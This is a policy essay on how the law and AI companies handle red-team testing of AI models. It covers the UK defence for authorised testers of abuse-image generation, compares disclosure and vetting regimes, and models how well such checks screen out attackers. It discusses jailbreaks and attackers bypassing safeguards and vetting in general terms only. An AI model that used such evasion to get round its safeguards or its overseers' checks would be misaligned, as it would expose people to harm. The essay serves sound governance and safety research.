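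Good intentions give only limited legal protection. Someone charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child has a defence if they can prove that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which involved a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research could be such a reason, but told courts to be sceptical of the claim. Making an image is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years and no general exception for research.

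The law has held back even specialists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds illegal images online and gets them removed, and its staff look at such material every day. Over two months in 2025, it dealt with 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on a single chatbot website. Its analysts later found other chatbot pages that displayed pictures of known victims, but they could not test whether the chatbots themselves generated illegal images. IWF (2026) told the government in May that such a test was beyond the charity's "current legal remit".

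Developers had the same difficulty. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from these tests or faced significant legal risk. They could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked.

The government announced the defence on 12 November 2025, alongside figures from the IWF. Reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025, according to UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Each report refers to a web page that may hold many images. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but more of them showed the most severe abuse.

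### What the Act settles and what it leaves open

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) allows the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to make regulations that give a defence to people the minister has authorised. Without such regulations, the Act does not protect any tester. The government said that the technology and home secretaries would choose whom to authorise.

The defence can cover investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to create illegal material. It can also cover testing whether a tool could create such material, even if the tool is an ordinary image generator whose makers never meant it for this use. The defence can extend to activities "in connection with" a test, which probably include storing the results. An authorised person who generated images for any other purpose would still be committing a crime.

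Section 112 lists the offences. For England and Wales these include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children
- possessing a "paedophile manual", which is written guidance on abusing children
- making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images
- possessing extreme pornography
- creating or sharing intimate images of adults without their consent

Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists. The original bill dealt only with tools for making child abuse images. Hanson's amendments added the offences involving adults and allowed tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children.

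The list already seems to have gaps. It omits two other offences created by the same Act, on pornography that shows sex between relatives or sexual activity with someone who appears to be under 16. A model under test could also produce an image covered by either offence. Ministers can add offences by regulation, and it is unclear whether they left these two out deliberately.

Most of the details that would show how strict the defence is are still to come.

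| Question | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test? | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises | The criteria and how to apply |
| How must testers store and delete images? | No rule, but ministers can set conditions | All the details |
| Whom must testers tell about a flaw? | No rule | Whether this becomes a condition |
| What if a tester breaks a condition? | Regulations may let ministers suspend or withdraw permission, and may create an offence punishable by a fine | Whether the tester also loses the defence |
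| Who pays for the scheme? | Ministers may charge fees to recover their costs | The amount |

The earlier version of the power mentioned keeping information from tests, but the final text does not. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards". They also planned to convene experts in AI and child safety to help design rules that would protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and support the people who have to see them.

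The most important question is what happens when a tester breaches a condition. Suppose an authorised tester has to delete every image within a week but keeps some for a year. If the tester still has the defence, the worst penalty may be a fine, but if the breach removes the defence, the tester could go to prison for possession. Removing the defence would be a stronger deterrent, but it could also make an honest technician guilty of a sexual offence for deleting an image late. The regulations could avoid both weak deterrence and convictions for honest delays by removing the defence only for serious or deliberate breaches.

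### In force, but apparently not in use

When sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, they only gave ministers the power to make regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State must then authorise particular testers. There is no public sign that either step has happened. Until both have, a developer or charity that runs one of these tests is in the same legal position as before.

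Parliament will not vote on individual testers. The Home Office argued in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that choosing them is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It also wanted to approve new testers quickly, so that a change of personnel would not interrupt the work. But the Act does not require ministers to publish the names of those they authorise or explain a refusal. Unless the regulations add such a duty, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether ministers are choosing fairly.

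The new offence of possessing an AI model adapted to produce abuse images was also not yet in force in August 2026. The delay doesn't help testers much, because making images with such a model is already a crime.

### Why ministers want to choose the testers

The Act does not restrict the defence to a profession or a type of organisation. A "person" in British law can be a company, a charity or an individual. The restriction comes from the stated intentions of ministers, who have named AI developers and the IWF as examples and have spoken of "trusted organisations". The Home Office memorandum adds that ministers could authorise staff in their own departments.

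The government's reasons are mainly about control. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, the policing minister, Jones (2026), told a Scottish parliamentary committee that one minister should decide for the whole UK, instead of sharing the power with Scottish ministers, because permission to rely on a defence to serious crimes is "a legally sensitive matter". Separate authorities might set different safeguards and leave testers unsure which rules applied. The Home Office also worried that an authorised tester might ignore the safety conditions, and compliance is easier to monitor in a small group.

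These are good reasons for having a list, but they don't show who should be on it. A university with secure computers and an ethics committee might meet the same conditions as a developer. The proposed British defence for security researchers has a similar weakness, because it would depend more on accreditation than on what the researcher did.

The government's two examples also have ties to the industry. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and the IWF gets much of its funding from technology companies. The charity has been an outspoken critic of that industry, so its funding is no reason to leave it out, but these ties are a reason to include some testers who don't depend on AI companies for money.

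### The case for compulsory tests

Jones described the defence as "narrow and voluntary". The defence allows developers to look for the flaw but does not require them to. The NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that testing "cannot be optional" and called for a legal duty on developers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

The objection is strong because the developers most likely to volunteer already take the problem seriously. A company that sells an image generator with few safeguards has little reason to apply for permission, pay a fee and collect evidence against its own product. Outside testers can partly make up for this. An authorised charity could download a freely available model and test it on its own computers without asking the developer. The charity needs an account to test a model that runs only on the company's servers,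 and the Act does not stop the company from closing that account.

Compulsory testing would still have needed this defence or something like it, because Parliament could hardly order companies to break the criminal law. The defence could therefore be a first step towards a duty to test, but ministers seem reluctant to go further. In early December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models in general, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

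That argument is weaker for abuse imagery than for most other risks, because few companies would want to admit publicly that they left Britain to avoid checking whether their product makes sexual images of children. But a badly written duty could still do harm by forcing small developers to handle illegal material without the staff or secure equipment to do so safely. A law could instead require them to have an authorised specialist do the test.

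### Academics, journalists and the position in the United States

An academic could ask for authorisation once there is a procedure, but the government has published no promise to include universities. Fees and security requirements may also rule out small research groups. Independent researchers would probably find it even harder to get authorised, because ministers talk about organisations and the IWF (2025), in welcoming the plan, said it expects "designated bodies" to do the testing.

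A journalist who suspected that a popular app could make illegal images would need a minister's permission to test it, and might have to reveal the story to get it. The usual objection to licensing journalists is weaker here, because the permission would cover an act that is a crime for everyone else, and the journalist could still publish what victims, former employees or authorised testers said. But if ministers authorised only developers and charities that work with them, journalists would have to rely on those organisations to find the flaw and agree to discuss it.

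United States federal law appears to have no equivalent to the British scheme. It has a narrow defence for someone charged with possessing fewer than three images who promptly and in good faith destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That suits a person who comes across an image by accident. It would be little use to a developer that deliberately tests a model many times, and it does not cover making the images. The British government described its measure as "one of the first of its kind in the world", so there were probably few foreign schemes to copy in 2025. It is unclear whether any bill now before Congress would create a defence similar to Britain's.

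### What permission in advance can do

British law often lets people justify their conduct after the event. For example, the new offence of possessing pornography that shows strangulation has a defence for anyone who can prove a legitimate reason for having it. Parliament could have created a similar defence for people who test AI models, which academics and reporters could have used without applying for permission first.

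It would have worked badly for abuse imagery, because an honest tester and a criminal can leave almost identical evidence. Suppose the police find 50 generated images on a laptop, and the owner says they came from a safety test. The records show repeated requests, attempts to get past the safeguards and a folder of results, but a collector's laptop could show the same. In computer security, an honest tester can stop after opening one record and report the flaw within a day, which a thief is unlikely to do. With abuse imagery, the first image is already illegal, and a collector could prepare a report to a developer as cover.

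When someone claims to be an authorised tester, the police can check the list with the Home Office before they decide whether to make an arrest. Anyone who is not on the list also cannot plausibly say they thought they had permission. The list does not prove that everyone on it is honest, because an authorised organisation could employ someone who wants the images, and that person would have better access to them than before.

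This is why the conditions matter as much as the list. Before a test creates any images, ministers can require secure storage, restricted access and prompt deletion. A court can later punish a careless tester, but it cannot recall an image that has spread online. Many of these images use real children's faces, so a leak would harm someone who never agreed to the research.

Permission in advance also affects whether the tests happen. A tester whose only protection is a defence at trial risks arrest, the loss of computers and public suspicion of a sexual offence. A university or company lawyer would be right to advise against such testing, however good the defence. Authorised testers could know their legal position before they started.

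These advantages depend on the output being illegal and on how much harm a single copy can do, so they are a much weaker argument for requiring a minister's permission to test a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice.

Advance permission also doesn't help someone who produces an illegal image by accident. A researcher studying racial stereotypes in an image generator would have no reason to apply for permission, but the model might still return an illegal picture. Producing it unknowingly may not be a crime, but keeping it as evidence of the flaw could be. The American rule for people who promptly destroy or report what they find would suit this researcher better than advance authorisation. Britain could adopt a similar rule alongside its authorised testers, with clear instructions on whom to call and when to delete the file.

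## The criteria compared: registration, deadlines, harm limits, motive and threats

The nine regimes use much the same criteria in different combinations. They differ more in who applies them, whether a judge, a minister or the company whose product is being tested.

| Regime | Status | Motive | Limits on harm | Reporting and publication | Threats and gain | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
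| US charging policy | None | Access solely for good-faith research | Test designed to avoid harming people | No deadline | No extortion | Federal prosecutors | None, though a court tries any charge |
| Belgian hacking law | None | No intent to defraud or harm | Only what is necessary | Reports within 24 and 72 hours; authority approves publication | No pay unless agreed first | Courts | Yes |
| Bug bounties | Usually none | Often "good faith" | Only what proves the flaw | Company first | No extortion | The company | Rarely outside the company |
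| European journalism test | Doing journalism | Good faith | Breaking the law counts against the journalist | Accurate and reliable | No set rule | Courts | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | A link through work | None | Publish only what reveals the breach | Usually report first, then wait about three months | Penalties for knowing lies | Courts | Yes |
| EU vetted data access | Research organisation | Study of risks in the EU | Secure data, and no more than needed | Publish results free of charge | Independent of commercial interests | National regulator | Probably, in court |
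| Measure 3.5 of the EU code | Probably only evaluators the developer chose | No general test | No deliberate disruption or danger to the public | Developer can usually delay publication by 30 business days | No threats | Developer, supervised by the AI Office | None in the code |
| AI companies' vetting | Identity, plus a track record for higher tiers | Stated use | List of forbidden uses | None | No extortion | The company | None outside the company |
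| UK image-testing defence | Minister's authorisation | Testing only | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | None in the Act | Secretary of State | None in the Act |

None of the last three regimes, the ones written for AI, sets out an appeal to an independent body. In Belgium, an honest tester can present the evidence to a court. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium may also test the system to verify how someone found a flaw, so the court need not rely only on the two sides' accounts.

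### Costly signals

Honest testers and attackers can both try to meet a criterion, so it helps to compare how hard it is for each of them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied this problem for employers, who cannot see how productive applicants will be and must judge them by things like education. Spence used "signal" for a characteristic that people can change by spending money, time or effort. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the less productive ones have to spend more to acquire it. If everyone has to spend the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing from it.

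Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers therefore gain by getting the education, so the employer can use it to tell the groups apart even though it made nobody more productive.

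Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups. Raising it within that range adds to the burden on the more productive workers without keeping anyone else out. Similarly, a company that adds paperwork to a check that already deters attackers only makes more work for honest applicants.

Both groups in Spence's example earn the same wage if they get the education, but an attacker may gain far more from access than a researcher. Suppose access to a less restricted model is worth £1,000 to a researcher and £10,000 to a thief. A check that costs the researcher £500 and the thief £5,000 would not deter the thief, although it costs the thief ten times as much. To keep the thief out, it would have to cost them more than £10,000.

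Employers also correct their mistakes, because they eventually see how well people work. AI companies have less chance to, because a successful attacker hides and a refused researcher never gets to show how they would have used access. Spence noted that when some kinds of people stop applying, employers never find out whether their beliefs about those people were wrong. If freelancers stopped applying for access, AI companies could go on believing that freelancers were risky.

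### Registration and other status criteria

A verified identity is weak evidence of what someone intends, since the man who supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data really was an academic.

How hard it is to fake status depends on the evidence. A false declaration is free and a stolen identity costs some money, but a long record is harder to get quickly. For example, Anthropic lets a company's own red team support its application with a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. A criminal who needs access quickly can't produce that, though one who plans ahead might buy an established business.

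Some requirements, such as the physical security key that OpenAI requires from individuals, are as easy for dishonest people to meet as for honest ones. The key protects an approved account from thieves, but anyone can buy one, so owning it is not evidence of good faith.

Spence distinguished signals from "indices", which are characteristics people cannot choose, such as age. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 is an index, and its regional limits are close to one. These rules exclude a talented 17-year-old and a hospital's security engineer in an unsupported country, even if both are honest. Belgium avoids this problem by letting anyone report a flaw, even anonymously.

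In AI, status is most useful when a company has to decide what someone may do next and has little other evidence. It is much less useful for judging finished research, because a jailbreak works equally well whoever found it. A credential may also mean little outside its own field. Credit for finding a software flaw suggests that someone reports flaws properly, but not that they can safely store instructions for growing a pathogen. Spence made the same point about jobs, where a signal can be informative for one kind of work and not for another.

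### Deadlines

Reporting a software flaw can be good evidence that the finder is honest, because a thief who reports a flaw can no longer use it once the vendor repairs it, whereas an honest finder loses nothing. The evidence is weaker before the repair, because a dishonest finder can report the flaw and exploit it on the same day. Early reports can also leak, as may have happened with Microsoft's warnings about SharePoint.

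Reporting a flaw is a less reliable sign of good faith for AI because some flaws can't be fully fixed. An attacker who reports a jailbreak of this kind gives up very little, since they could build a reputation by reporting an old prompt and keep using a slightly different one.

Strict deadlines exclude people who are slow for innocent reasons, such as an amateur who tests models only after work. Belgium helps a little by letting several people submit one report if they all take responsibility for it.

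If many models share a flaw, their developers need a common date for making it public. According to the European Commission, companies that signed the EU code have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a standard procedure for shared flaws.

A fixed publication date is dangerous if describing the flaw is enough to let someone exploit it. Before allowing publication, Belgium's authority considers how easily others could exploit the flaw. It also checks whether a fix exists, but an AI developer may never have one.

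A tester could instead let a regulator check the dangerous material in private. Developers already do something like this under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Their reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. An outside tester could give a regulator similar samples and publish only the failure rate. The samples would have to be random, because hand-picked ones could make a rare failure look common.

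### Limits on harm

Limits on harm come closest to meeting Spence's condition, because a tester who stops after opening one patient's record can still report the flaw, while a thief who stops there gives up nearly everything they wanted.

The signal fails when an attacker needs only one item. A spy may want a single file, and someone who wants to make a weapon may need only one good answer from a chatbot. That person could stop after one successful prompt and appear more restrained than a researcher who makes 400 attempts to measure how often the safeguard fails. For AI, then, the number of attempts can be misleading, and it is more useful to know what the tester did with the answers.

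A good rule for AI testing would allow repeated attempts but require testers to plan the number in advance and explain why they need that many.

Some conduct rules are easy for honest people to follow but risky for attackers. Like Anthropic's bounty rules, the Belgian authority's guidance asks testers to label their traffic where possible, which few attackers would want to do.

OpenAI's approved security users give a similar signal, perhaps unintentionally. According to OpenAI, they have to switch on a setting in the app for its coding tool, Codex, to get fewer refusals. The company could therefore record when each account switched it on and compare that with the work the user described. This would not expose a clever attacker whose requests matched the description.

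### Motive

Institutions most want to know people's motives, but a good motive is very easy to claim. A motive test therefore tends to catch frank people more easily than skilled liars. It also excludes people who do useful work for mixed reasons, which is partly why Britain changed its law in 2013 so that a bad motive no longer defeats a whistleblower's claim.

Knowledge is easier to prove than motive. In hacking cases, the Department of Justice requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. Evidence of that knowledge can include technical barriers, written warnings and the defendant's own statements.

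OpenAI's rules for approved security users cover both motive and permission. They forbid work that could serve attack or defence if the person acts "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Contracts and emails can usually show whether someone had permission. The ban on malicious intent matters mainly when someone has permission but plans to misuse what they find.

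A jailbreak finder's motive matters as little as a whistleblower's, because other people can repeat the test. Motive matters more when a company decides whether to give someone a model with fewer safeguards, but the company may have little evidence of it beyond the applicant's own account.

### Threats and private gain

A demand for money to keep a flaw secret is strong evidence of bad faith. A rule against threats screens out extortionists very well, because they can obey it only by giving up their profit. Other attackers can obey it without giving up anything, since a spy wants to stay unnoticed and someone who plans to use a weapon recipe has no reason to contact the company.

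The rule also depends on the company applying it honestly, which Uber did not do when it called an extortion payment a bug bounty.

Rules against private gain, such as Portugal's, exclude more honest people than rules against threats do. A freelancer can ask whether a company pays for reports without committing extortion, but the request becomes suspicious if the company says no and the freelancer then threatens to release the details.

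A publication date can seem more threatening in AI than in ordinary software, because a software company can usually fix the flaw before the date arrives, while an AI developer may have no fix. The finder can make the date seem less like a threat by setting it in the first report, as Project Zero does. If five developers have the same flaw and the finder privately agrees to leave one of them out, the deal would look like selling silence.

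### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a less restricted model, and 2 per cent of them mean harm. A check that approves 90 per cent of the honest applicants and 20 per cent of the harmful ones would let in 8,820 honest people and 40 harmful ones, and would refuse 980 honest people. About one approved person in 220 would mean harm, compared with one applicant in 50.

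If attackers learn what the check looks for and 80 per cent of them pass, 160 get in, or about one approved person in 56. The company still refuses 980 honest people, but those it approves are hardly safer than the applicants as a whole. This is most likely to happen with criteria that are easy to meet, such as a declaration, because an attacker only needs to learn the right answer.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much damage one person can do. The table assumes each honest user produces £1,000 worth of good, and shows the total good minus the damage, in millions of pounds. Letting nobody in would produce zero.

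| Damage by each harmful person | Let everyone in | Use the check | Use the check after attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| £30,000 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| £100,000 | −10.2 | 4.8 | −7.2 |
| £10 million | −1,990 | −391 | −1,591 |

If each attacker does only £1,000 of damage, the company should let everyone in, because the check would prevent £160,000 of damage but lose £980,000 of good work. The check breaks even at £6,125 of damage per attacker, which is £980,000 divided by the 160 attackers it stops. Above £220,500 per attacker, the company should let nobody in, because the 40 who get through the check would do more harm than the honest users do good.

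Once attackers have learned to pass the check, it is the best choice only if the damage per person is between £24,500 and £55,125. If the damage is £100,000, closing the programme is now better, although the same check used to be the right choice.

Averages are less useful when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each attacker who gets in has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 33 per cent with 40 attackers and about 80 per cent with 160. No company could reasonably accept either risk, even if the check stopped most attackers.

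The calculation should count only the extra damage that access makes possible. If an attacker could download an equally capable model elsewhere, refusing them access prevents little damage. Similarly, the EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already available to download.

Under the code, developers should also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, partly because people may bypass the safeguards. In this example, a cautious company would plan for 160 attackers from the start.

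### Checks before access and checks afterwards

A company can check a person's status and stated purpose before giving them access, but most evidence about their conduct, disclosure and threats comes later. Past conduct can help the company judge good faith at both stages. For example, if someone reported a flaw properly last year, that is evidence of good faith when they apply this year.

Economists have studied a similar choice between regulating a risky activity in advance and making people pay for the harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that affect which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they are likely to be sued, and how much the system costs to run.

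There is often a reason to check tests afterwards rather than approve them in advance: the tester usually knows more about a planned test than the official who has to approve it. Shavell (1983) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that regulation does not reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator lacks knowledge. An AI company may similarly refuse a harmless study because its title sounds alarming, or approve a dangerous one with a dull title.

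Checking people afterwards can also cost less to run. A company that vets people in advance has to examine all 10,000 applicants. If it waits, it can investigate only the few whose conduct looks suspicious, though it still has to monitor everyone well enough to find them.

When the possible harm is large, people's limited ability to pay for it is a reason to check them in advance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. A student with £5,000 who causes £1 million of damage can lose only £5,000 in a lawsuit. If there is a one in ten chance that the victim sues and wins, the student's expected loss is £500. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it doesn't repair the damage, and neither prison nor a lawsuit deters someone who expects never to be caught.

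Checking afterwards therefore suits tests that can do only limited harm and are run by someone easy to find, such as a study of whether a chatbot gives biased housing advice. The researcher can use an ordinary account, and if they break a rule about storing answers, the company can deal with it later. Requiring approval first would delay useful work and prevent very little harm.

Checks in advance suit harms that nobody can undo, such as the release of weapon instructions or an attack on a power grid. The company still needs checks after it approves someone, because that person may change their plans or lose control of their account.

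For the many security tests that fall between these extremes, a company can grant a little access first and more if the person behaves well. As one safety measure, the EU code suggests that developers start with vetted users and gradually widen access as they monitor what happens. While Anthropic reviews an organisation's application for a higher security tier, it grants any lower tier the organisation already qualifies for.

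A patient attacker can do months of ordinary work to reach the next level. The delay should deter someone who wants quick results more than a government that can pay a team to wait. The company can also keep controls in place at the higher level. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and tells developers to check that their internet address is on an approved list.

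Developers can't use any of these controls on people who run downloaded models on their own computers. They can vet people before a release, but once the files are public, anyone can test the model without applying, reporting what they find or having an account that the developer could close.
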